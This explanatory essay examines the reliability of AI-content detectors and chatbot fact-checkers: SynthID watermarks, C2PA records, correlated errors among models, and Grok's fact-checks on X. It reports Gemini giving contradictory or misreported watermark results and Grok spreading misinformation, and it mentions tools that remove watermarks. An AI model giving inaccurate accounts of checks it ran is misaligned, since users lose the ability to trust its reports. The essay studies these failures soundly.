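The decoder produces a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which an image counts as marked. This lets them set the false-positive rate, at least for the images they test. Gowal and colleagues set it at 0.1 percent and tested the system on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. The decoder found 99.98 percent of the marks when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and 99.72 percent when all were at their strongest. The best rival system found 91 and 83 percent. Google ran these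 tests itself, on a version it offers to partners. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that the documentation for the public detector gives no error rates.

### Accidental traces, deliberate marks and signed records

Trained detectors rely on accidental traces that can change with every new generator. SynthID's encoder works on the finished image, so it can add the same mark whichever program made it. A new Google generator therefore needn't make the watermark reader out of date, although a new way of compressing or altering images might make the mark harder to find. Gowal and colleagues add that even a perfect AI detector wouldn't establish where an image came from. A watermark can do this by carrying a short message, for example one that identifies the generator.

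Another approach is to attach a signed record of the item's history to the file. The common standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program logs what it did, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check will fail if somebody has changed the picture or the record since it was signed. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* reports that photos from Google's Pixel 10 phone come with a history of how the phone processed them, including a tag if AI filled in detail in a heavily zoomed picture.

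Unlike SynthID, a signed record can provide evidence that a picture is genuine. If a camera signed the file, someone probably took the picture with that camera, although they may have pointed it at a screen showing a fake. The record's main weakness is that it is easy to lose. Many websites discard it, a screenshot doesn't include it, and anyone can delete it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything.

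Some tools check for more than a SynthID watermark. According to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), Gemini can now also read C2PA records, and OpenAI's tool looks for other signs of provenance. This might explain the result of a small experiment in eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), in which OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The tool may have found a record attached to the original, or the screenshot may have damaged the watermark.

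### Why a mark is better evidence than no mark

The public reader gives one of two results. "Watermark detected" means an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means the reader found no clear signal, though Google warns that AI may still have made the file.

To see how much each answer should change a belief, suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of the images people check are AI-made and that 40 percent of AI-made images carry a mark. The detector finds 95 percent of marks and wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 1,000 genuine images.

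Of 10,000 images, 2,000 are then AI-made, and 800 of those carry a mark. The watermark reader finds 760 of these marks and also reports a mark in 8 of the 8,000 genuine images, so 760 of its 768 positive answers, or about 99 percent, are correct. It finds nothing in the other 9,232 images, of which 1,240, or about 13 percent, are AI-made. A positive answer therefore raises the probability that an image is AI-made from 20 to 99 percent, while a negative answer lowers it only to 13 percent. The likelihood ratios are 380 for a positive answer and 0.62 for a negative one.

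A better reader would hardly change the second figure, because most of the AI-made images it misses have no mark to find:

| Illustrative case | AI-made if a mark is found | AI-made if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 99.0% | 13.4% |
| The reader never misses a mark | 99.0% | 13.1% |
| Every AI-made image carries a mark | 99.6% | 1.2% |

Even 40 percent may be too high for deliberate fakes, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark or try one of the programs that, according to the EBU, people have built to remove SynthID marks. If only 10 percent of such fakes carry a mark, finding none lowers the probability of a fake from 20 to about 18 percent. So if the woman with the clip of the minister's resignation uploads it and the detector finds no mark, she should change her mind very little.

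A positive answer can be much more useful, as it was in July 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and made few public appearances since. A picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, then spread on Reddit and X. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* adds that the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms. With the illustrative figures, even someone who had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the picture was AI-made should have raised this to about 98 percent, though they would have learned nothing about McConnell's health.

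### When a chatbot reports the result

*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that users could ask Gemini whether Google's AI had made an image. Gizmodo quotes Google as explaining that Gemini would check for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning". An answer could therefore combine the result of the watermark check with what Gemini inferred from the image, and users might not be able to tell them apart.

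Suppose the chatbot randomly reverses the reader's result 2 percent of the time. It turns about 15 of the 768 positive results into negative answers, which makes little difference. But it also turns about 185 of the 9,232 negative results into positive answers, and about 160 of those images are genuine. Users now get about 937 positive answers, of which 770 are correct, so the share of positive answers that are correct falls from 99 percent to 82 percent. The likelihood ratio of a positive answer falls from 380 to 18, while a negative answer is almost as informative as before.

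An error rate of 2 percent does so much damage because it is 20 times the reader's own false-positive rate. The damage is greater where fakes are rare. If 1 percent of images are AI-made, a positive result is right 79 percent of the time when it comes from the reader, but only 16 percent when it comes from the chatbot.

Some of Gemini's errors in 2026 were more complicated. On 22 January the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that when journalists at The Intercept uploaded both versions to Gemini and asked about SynthID, it answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered the crying version. The Intercept published the finding.

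Google then told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce this result, so they asked Gemini again. This time it called the crying version "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic. In a third answer less than an hour later, it said that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The second answer was almost certainly Gemini's own mistake. It didn't mention SynthID, though the reporters had asked for it by name, and it got the woman's expression wrong. The first and third answers contradict each other about the watermark, so at least one was wrong. Either the SynthID reader gave the wrong result or Gemini misreported it. The reporters couldn't find out which, because they had no other way to look for the watermark, and Google never explained the discrepancy.

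The third answer may have been right. Somebody had clearly altered the picture, since Noem's version showed no tears and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she hadn't cried. But they could have used another company's software. A fake picture may have no Google mark, so reporting that it has none can be correct even though calling it authentic would be wrong.

In *Warning*, an article for the site Lead Stories, the fact-checker Schenk describes an error he found in July that anyone could reproduce. He had Gemini make a picture of a robot and turn it into a short video, then took an ordinary photo and video of himself. In each of four chats with Gemini, he uploaded one AI-made item and one real item and asked about the watermark in each. Two chats began with the AI-made item and two with the real one. In all four, Gemini repeated its first result for the second item. The screen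 briefly showed Gemini contacting the verification tool each time, so Schenk suspected that the error arose between the tool and the chatbot's reply. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests seemed to confirm this.

In those chats, Gemini's answer about the second item depended only on what the user had uploaded first, so it was no evidence about the second item and had a likelihood ratio of 1. A careful user who first tested Gemini on an image they knew to be AI-made would have seen it answer correctly. If they had then uploaded a genuine photograph in the same chat, Gemini would have reported that it carried a watermark. That user could have done worse than someone who skipped the test. An average error rate for Gemini would have hidden this pattern, but a user who knew about it could have avoided the problem by starting a new chat.

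The public reader shows its result without a chatbot in between, which should prevent mistakes of this kind. The reader's own mistakes remain.

### Five politicians' pictures

In October the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

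The detector may have found watermarks that weren't there, which Google concedes can happen in very rare cases. Or the watermarks may have been real because someone had used AI for a minor edit, such as brightening a face or removing a passer-by. The politicians' denials don't rule this out, since a politician may not know what an aide did to a picture. Google's decision to update the detector suggests that something was wrong, but not necessarily that all five results were false.

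The camera's original file could help decide between these explanations. If the detector finds a watermark in the posted copy but not in the original, some program probably added it later. If it also finds one in an original that no AI tool has processed, the result is a false positive.

Whether Full Fact's five false positives are few or many depends on how many genuine pictures it checked. According to Rijo, Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If 800,000 of those concern genuine items and the watermark reader wrongly finds a mark in 1 in 1,000 of them, it makes 800 such errors a day. At that rate, someone would expect to check about 5,000 genuine pictures to find five errors. If Full Fact checked far fewer, and the five pictures really had no watermark, the reader was much less accurate on politicians' pictures than this illustrative rate assumes.

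A correct result can also mislead people. SynthID marks the finished image, so a real photograph that AI has brightened can carry the same sort of mark as an AI-generated scene. For video and audio, the public watermark reader shows which segments carry a mark, but for images it reports only whether there is one. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could have Gemini brighten it, then spread the new copy and invite everyone to check it for a watermark. The result would be correct, because AI had edited the copy, but many people would wrongly conclude that the event never happened. The best defence is to find an earlier copy without the mark and compare the two, which is how Noem's version of the arrest image revealed what somebody had changed.

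### What entitles people to trust an instrument

One reason to trust an instrument is knowing how it works. Hacking (1981) gives an example in *Do We See Through a Microscope?* Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until the squares are invisible to the naked eye, and make it in metal. Under a microscope, the grid and its letters reappear. Hacking thinks it would be absurd to doubt that the grid is really there, because people made it to be that way.

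A watermark gives a similar reason for trust. Google knows what signal it put into the image and designed the decoder to find only that signal. A trained detector relies on traces that generators leave by accident, so its makers have no comparable knowledge of what to look for.

But this knowledge of SynthID is limited. Google's researchers chose the training goals but did not design the pattern, which the networks learned. We can use physics to predict when a mercury thermometer will fail, but Google's engineers have no theory that predicts which genuine photographs will score above the threshold. The mechanism explains why unmarked pictures should rarely trigger the watermark reader, but engineers can only find the actual rate by testing.

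Anyone can easily test a watermark reader on a few images whose origin they know, as Schenk did, by making a marked image with Gemini and taking an unmarked one with a camera. But to be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need to check about 3,000 genuine pictures without a single error. Outsiders can't easily run such a test because the public reader has daily limits and its terms forbid bulk checking by software.

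These limits make sense because an attacker who could use the decoder freely might keep making small changes to an image until the mark disappeared. Gowal and colleagues mention restricting the number of queries as one defence. But the same restriction keeps out people who want to check whether the decoder is accurate.

Tests also have to match how people use the instrument. In 1610 the astronomer Martin Horky complained that Galileo's telescope worked wonderfully on earth but deceived people when pointed at the sky. Horky was wrong about the sky, but it was fair to ask whether success with distant towers, which anyone could walk up to and inspect, proved that the telescope was accurate near Jupiter. Google's accuracy tests used photographs from ImageNet, a research collection more than ten years old. Phones now process pictures in ways they didn't then, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent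 on ImageNet may not hold for a photo in a politician's latest post.

The people who maintain an instrument also help warrant trust in it. Their work matters more for software than for a thermometer, which changes little from year to year. Google can change its watermark reader overnight, and a test of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Users therefore depend on the maintainers to look for errors, respond to complaints and test again after every change.

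Ordinary users can meet this standard without knowing anything about an instrument's mechanism, tests or maintenance. Most people couldn't explain how to calibrate a thermometer, but they have reason to trust one because they live among people who check thermometers, and who would find out and complain if a popular brand were often wrong. Like Hardwig's layperson, they need only good reason to believe that somebody else has the evidence.

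For SynthID, that evidence is better for positive answers than for negative ones, and public complaints may widen the gap. A photographer whose genuine photograph is flagged knows the detector is wrong and can say so, but when the detector misses a watermark, the only person who knows may be the forger, who won't complain. Google also responded unevenly to complaints in 2026. It fixed the fault that Schenk reported and updated the detector after Full Fact's investigation, but it told The Intercept's reporters, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

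### When the generator's maker runs the only reader

Google owns both Gemini and the public watermark reader, and OpenAI's tool can't detect Google's watermarks, so anyone checking a picture for one has to rely on Google. This reliance isn't completely circular, because outsiders can test the system on images they made themselves. But they have no independent way to check a disputed result, such as the one for the White House picture.

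Google also has an interest in the answer, because a positive result means its own product may have helped to make a hoax, while a negative result clears that product. People are usually right to give more weight to an admission than to a denial, which is another reason to trust positive answers more. But Google also has an incentive to report marks, since it wants people to see that its watermark works and it sells AI detection to businesses. There is no evidence that Google has ever concealed a mark, but users currently have to trust that it is honest.

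Publishing the decoder would solve this problem, but attackers could then study it to remove or forge watermarks. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to resist attackers with limited information and computing power, and they consider perfect security impossible. They hope cryptographic signatures will one day let the public read watermarks safely. Anyone can already check the signature on a C2PA record, but these records are much easier to remove than a watermark.

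Until there is a better method, Google could give the watermark reader to an independent laboratory under a promise of secrecy. The laboratory could measure the false-positive rate on many thousands of recent photographs, repeat the test after each update, and examine disputed results. The Intercept's reporters gave Google their files and details of their queries so the company could consult its records. An outside examiner with access to those records might have found out whether the mistake came from the reader or from Gemini.

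Legal rules focus more on making watermark detectors available than on who runs them. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool for images, video and audio. Legislators postponed the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, so on that timetable the duty is now in force. The EU's AI Act has a rule on marking AI-made content so that software can recognise it. In July, Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google would sign the Act's accompanying code on transparency.

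California's law only requires a company's tool to recognise content that the company's own AI made or altered. The public therefore gets more detection tools, and each company may run its own. Someone could check a suspicious picture with all of them and find nothing, and the picture might still have come from a smaller company's generator or a model the forger runs at home.

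## Two detectors that agree: what a second machine's verdict adds

Someone who doubts a detector's verdict can run the item through a second detector. The client who turned down the ghostwriter Sally McGraw had flags from several detectors, and a person who finds no watermark in a picture may then ask two chatbots about it. The second verdict can add a lot or nothing, depending on how often both tools are wrong about the same items.

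Suppose two detectors each catch 90 percent of AI-made items and wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine ones, so that a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 18. When both flag an item, the ratio is

18 × (a ÷ g)

Here a is the share of AI-made items flagged by the first detector that the second also flags, and g is the same share for genuine items. If the detectors' errors are independent, a and g are the second detector's usual rates, and the two ratios multiply.

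| Second detector | a | g | Ratio for two flags | Chance the item is AI-made, if 1 in 100 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 18 | 15% |
| Shares some of its mistakes | 95% | 30% | 57 | 37% |
| Independent | 90% | 5% | 324 | 77% |

A single flag also gives 15 percent, so the copy adds nothing. In the middle row, the second detector clears 70 percent of the first one's false alarms, but its flag multiplies the odds by only about 3, compared with 18 if it were independent.

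### A test on old web pages

To measure how often two detectors share false alarms, researchers need many texts that people certainly wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found them in Common Crawl, an archive of regular copies of much of the public web. Their paper, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimates that about 24 percent of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. Of the 71 copies of the web they sampled, 30 date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the models behind it. As with the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, almost every flag on those pages must be false. Earlier programs such as GPT-2 had generated a little of the text on the web, so the detectors may be slightly better than the test suggests.

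The researchers ran two detectors that work differently: a free version of the classifier Pangram, and Binoculars, which compares two language models' word probabilities and needs no labelled examples.

Going by the published rates, the free Pangram wrongly flagged about 10.4 percent of the 1.77 million English pages from the early years, and Binoculars about 2.95 percent. Most of Pangram's false alarms were on pages that mixed English with another language. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would flag 10.4 percent of 2.95 percent of the pages, or 5,422 using unrounded figures. The number of pages both flagged was 5,278.

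This near-perfect independence may be partly luck. Among pages entirely in English, the free Pangram made more false alarms on long texts than on short ones, while Binoculars made more on short texts. These opposite weaknesses reduce the overlap between their errors, so on pages of equal length the errors may be somewhat more correlated than the totals suggest.

On AI-written text, the two detectors' results were correlated. Visokay and colleagues used RAID, a public collection of texts that researchers had AI models write. Both detectors caught 1,670 of its 2,891 English texts, when independence would have given 1,512. Combining these figures with the false alarms on old pages gives the following ratios:

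| Result | AI-written texts | Old web pages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Pangram flags | 72% | 10.4% | 6.9 |
| Binoculars flags | 73% | 2.95% | 25 |
| Both flag | 58% | 0.30% | 194 |
| Neither flags | 13% | 87% | 0.15 |

The correlation makes a double flag slightly stronger evidence than multiplying the two separate ratios would suggest (about 170), because the detectors tend to catch the same AI texts but don't share false alarms. They also tend to miss the same AI texts, which makes a double clearance weaker evidence. Its ratio is 0.15, but would be 0.09 if the misses were independent.

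The ratio of 194 is probably much too high for today's web. In the most recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that the free Pangram flagged, compared with 80 percent in RAID. Even if a quarter of the pages Pangram flagged were false alarms, a second flag from Binoculars would multiply the odds by only about 3 to 6. Independence alone therefore doesn't make a second opinion valuable. A detector that flagged pages at random would also make independent errors, but its agreement would add no evidence.

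Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, the same company's commercial detector. It is far more accurate than the free version but misses many of the same texts. In RAID, it missed about 13 percent of all the AI texts but 36 percent of those the free version had missed. Because Pangram 4 almost never flags human text, its clearance alone multiplies the odds of AI authorship by about 0.13. If the free version has already cleared the text, Pangram 4's clearance lowers the odds less, multiplying them by 0.36. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it as an independent detector would "count the same evidence twice".

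### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Engineers can build two text detectors on different principles, but assistants from different companies are more alike because their developers train them on much of the same public text, including Common Crawl.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more than 33 percent of the time. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When two of the best assistants agree, they may therefore be right very often, but mainly because each is right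 very often on its own, and the second may add little to the first.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

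effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent models of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority answer was wrong 37 percent of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six.

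Other studies also found that models' errors overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

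*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs would predict. That is only 17 problems, and some may have had a wrong answer key or an answer in a form that the grading program didn't recognise, in which case the models did better than their scores show. The models' agreement is consistent with both shared mistakes and faulty grading, so someone would have to work through the problems to find out which occurred.

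Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent models would both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, the average that the researchers found across model families in one set of tests, they would both accept 2.2 percent. In the same tests, the average correlation within a family was 0.36, but switching to different families lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another set of tests it didn't lower the rate at all.

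These experiments mostly used questions about language, law, mathematics and general facts, so the correlation might be higher or lower when people ask whether a video is genuine. Much depends on what the assistants find when they search the web. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that 96 percent of the pages cited by four AI search tools were cited by only one of them. But different pages can repeat the same story. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a concept they had invented, and four search tools cited it within a week. Most of the researchers' other topics didn't spread like this. A user who asked all four tools about the invented concept might have taken their answers as four separate confirmations, although they all came from the same researchers.

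### The gauge that is always right

A user could also try to check a tool's accuracy by recording its verdicts. Whether this works depends on how the user decides which verdicts were correct.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and from this she infers that the gauge is right. She does the same every day, and eventually concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. A broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the gauge works. Titelbaum calls such an inquiry "no-lose" because it could support the gauge but never count against it.

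Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so on this view she is justified in believing each reading, and it is hard to explain why she can't use the readings together as evidence that the gauge is reliable. Barnett thinks she went wrong earlier, because if a source's reliability is in question, it is illegitimate to appeal to that source on any matter, including how much fuel is in the tank. This is close to Fricker's requirement of independent evidence about a speaker. A defender of default trust would let Roxanne believe the gauge until something counted against it. But even someone who allows her to believe the first reading can deny that she learns anything more about the gauge from ten days of such readings.

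Few people would make Roxanne's mistake openly, but a second tool can hide it. Suppose two assistants each judge 80 percent of pictures correctly as real or fake, and a user estimates the first one's accuracy by how often the second agrees with it. They agree on 60 percent of the pictures if their errors never coincide, 68 percent if their errors are independent, and 100 percent if their errors are identical. The first assistant's accuracy is 80 percent in every case, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how much their errors overlap.

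Professional tests can have this fault too. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of less accurate models, because the key marks shared mistakes as correct, and lowers the scores of more accurate models. Kohli avoided a newer collection of test questions because some of its "correct" answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, which would have made testing similar models circular.

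Such circles could become more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that a third of purely English web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026. Developers train new models on the web, and assistants search it for evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found several websites where every page that AI search tools cited was very likely AI-generated. If AI also labels the test items, one model's false claim could pass into a web page, then into a second model, and then into the answer key that researchers use to test a third, and every comparison would still show high accuracy.

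Contradictory answers can show that AI tools are unreliable, even when nobody knows which answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Grok contradicted itself about the Netanyahu café video, so some of its answers were wrong. The five image detectors that NewsGuard tested disagreed on 35 of 45 pictures, so at least one was wrong each time. But consistent answers don't show that a tool is reliable, because a model that accepts the false claim in a pair and rejects the true one is also consistent.

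### Eyesight and memory are circular too

One could reply that this objection would rule out all knowledge. William Alston pointed out in his 1986 paper *Epistemic Circularity* that the simplest argument for trusting our senses is their track record, and that we need our senses to establish it. If I think I see a cup on the table, I can confirm that it's there only by looking again or touching it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston found the same problem with memory, introspection and reasoning. He thought such circular arguments can still justify their conclusions. If we may trust our senses without independent proof, the reply goes, we may also trust AI.

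But we have no alternative to perception as a whole, and anyone who refused to trust it until they had independent proof would have to give up nearly all their beliefs. We can check a detector independently. Roxanne could put a measured amount of fuel in an empty tank and see whether the gauge reads correctly, and someone who doubts a detector can test it on a photograph they took themselves. Alston's argument is a reason to accept circularity where it is unavoidable, not where a check is available.

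Our senses can also fail the tests we give them. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight. A person who misjudges a step stumbles, and someone who misremembers an appointment finds an empty room. These checks rely on perception too, but unlike Roxanne's record, they can reveal a mistake, and sometimes do. By contrast, a person who wrongly believes a video is genuine may never run into anything that corrects them, and if they ask another assistant with the same blind spot, it will confirm the mistake.

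Hive's score for the café video and Gemini's repeated watermark results are also positive evidence that detectors and assistants make mistakes about what is genuine. Even philosophers who allow trust by default would say that such a record can defeat that trust. People also make mistakes about what they see, but most have learned a good deal about when that happens, such as in fog or at a great distance.

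AI could become as hard to do without as memory is now if nearly all records passed through it and few people knew how to check them in other ways. Individuals would then have a better excuse for relying on it, but the tools wouldn't be any more accurate. Society would also have lost the means of checking their accuracy, which is a good reason to preserve other methods while they still exist.

### Evidence from outside the circle

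The test by Visokay and colleagues isn't circular, because the age of the pages, rather than another detector, shows that people wrote them. They did use Pangram 4 to check a sample of 20,100 old pages for early AI text, and it flagged only 2. This would be weak evidence on its own, since the same company made both versions of Pangram. But early AI text was already unlikely, given the history of the technology.

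A dated archive is weaker evidence about the present, because people may write differently now and newer models do. It can't show whether or how the detectors' error rates have changed since 2021. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 27.7 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026 if the rates had stayed the same, and about 24 percent, their main estimate, if the rates had changed once. In a small trial where the rate of false alarms could keep drifting, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed.

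New items of known origin can help with this. Visokay and colleagues used one collection for which other researchers had recruited people to write 353 essays and scientific texts, 95 without AI and 258 with it. Those researchers also recorded how much of the wording the AI had produced. The free version of Pangram flagged 94 percent of the texts written with AI, and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Such collections are expensive and cover only the models and kinds of writing the researchers chose, so someone has to keep making new ones.

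For a single photograph or video, a witness can say whether the event happened, and *geolocation* can establish where by matching landmarks or interiors with maps and older pictures. Witnesses sometimes lie, and a forger can copy a real location. But a blurred background that misleads a detector doesn't change what a café's staff remember or what a design studio filmed six months earlier. When such sources agree with a detector, they provide much stronger evidence than a second detector from the same company would.

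AI can help people find this evidence, which they can then check themselves. The woman with the clip of the minister's resignation could ask an assistant for other recordings of the announcement, and it might link to a broadcaster's own footage from another angle. If she watches that footage on the broadcaster's website, her belief no longer depends on the assistant's assessment of the clip. But she is still relying on the assistant if she only reads its report that the footage matches.

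## Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, many people read an assistant's report without checking further. A user who doubts a post replies to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts a public answer underneath. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of these questions from January and February 2026 and found that Grok typically answered in about a minute. Community Notes, which users write, rarely appeared on the same posts. When they did, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

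In March 2025, X began letting users tag Grok in posts to ask it questions. According to the news site Indicator, "is this true" was the most common message people sent to Grok over the following six months. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a sample of 169,137 messages from the first three months and found that 76.8 percent of the users had tagged Grok only once, though the sample misses some users' other messages. Use rises in a crisis, as it did when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Mentions of Grok jumped that day from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Five days later, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use Grok to check any post.

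Wack and Warren had another AI model sort these questions, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question, for example because the user was mocking whoever wrote the post. But people who ask Grok sincerely may get an answer that other systems rarely give, which is that a post is true. Community Notes can't display a note saying that a post is accurate, and only 8 percent of the verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks were "true". Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post may find no other source that confirms it.

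### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines the English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's assistant, between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. The latest version counts 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. Bobek and colleagues put the share at 17.8 percent for Grok, but they included other languages and had an AI model judge the purpose of each message.

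Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0 percent of the time, so the bots' rates are less poor than they look.

Fact-checkers can disagree without being careless. If a post gives a correct crime figure but leaves out that crime has fallen, one may rate it true and another misleading. "Accuracy" in such a study means agreement with a fact-checker, and even a source that never made a mistake couldn't reach 100 percent. To see how much this matters, suppose that every post has one correct rating out of three: true, false or mixed. A fact-checker gives the correct rating with probability p, and otherwise gives either wrong one equally often. If their errors are independent, two fact-checkers agree with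 probability

p² + (1 − p)² ÷ 2

Setting this to 0.64 gives a p of about 0.79. A bot that is right with probability q then agrees with a fact-checker with probability

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) ÷ 2

| Source | Agreement with a fact-checker | Share of correct ratings on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A source that is always right | 79% | 100% |
| Another fact-checker | 64.0% | 79% |
| Perplexity | 57.7% | 69% |
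| Grok | 54.5% | 65% |

The last column is only an illustration. If fact-checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than it shows. Some posts may also have no single correct rating, so we can measure whether fact-checkers agree on them but not whether they are accurate.

The latest version of the paper has a larger sample of 188 posts. On these, the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time and Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9 percent of the time, so Grok looks almost as good as another fact-checker. Wack and Warren don't say whether these figures describe the bot on X or the same model reached through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. In the earlier version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other when it was reached through the API, but less often on X. A model's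 good test results are therefore limited evidence about the bot that a company builds from it.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases one rated the post true and the other false.

To judge how far to trust a "true" from Grok, a user needs to know how often Grok also calls misleading posts true. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the first version of the study, in which the bots rated as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Suppose that Grok calls 25 percent of misleading posts and 80 percent of accurate ones true. It is then 3.2 times as likely to call an accurate post true as a misleading one, and if half of the posts people ask about are accurate, a post that Grok calls true is accurate 76 percent of the time. The 80 percent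 and the half are both guesses. Wack and Warren's 51.4 percent can't be used as the share of posts that are accurate, because it is based on Grok's own verdicts.

### When people know which bot answered

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, though not when it came from Perplexity.

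X users are similarly divided. Those who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties question Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both bots are more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

A bot's name can be a good reason to trust it more or less. In May 2025, for example, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. But Grok's error rate doesn't depend on who reads the answer, so if members of one party believe a Grok fact-check more readily than members of the other, at least some of them are probably responding to their opinion of Musk or his company. The experiment also doesn't show that participants would have rejected a fact-check that was wrong.

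### One fake airport and 312 answers

In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. The post had more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counted 353 requests to Grok about the video and 312 answers.

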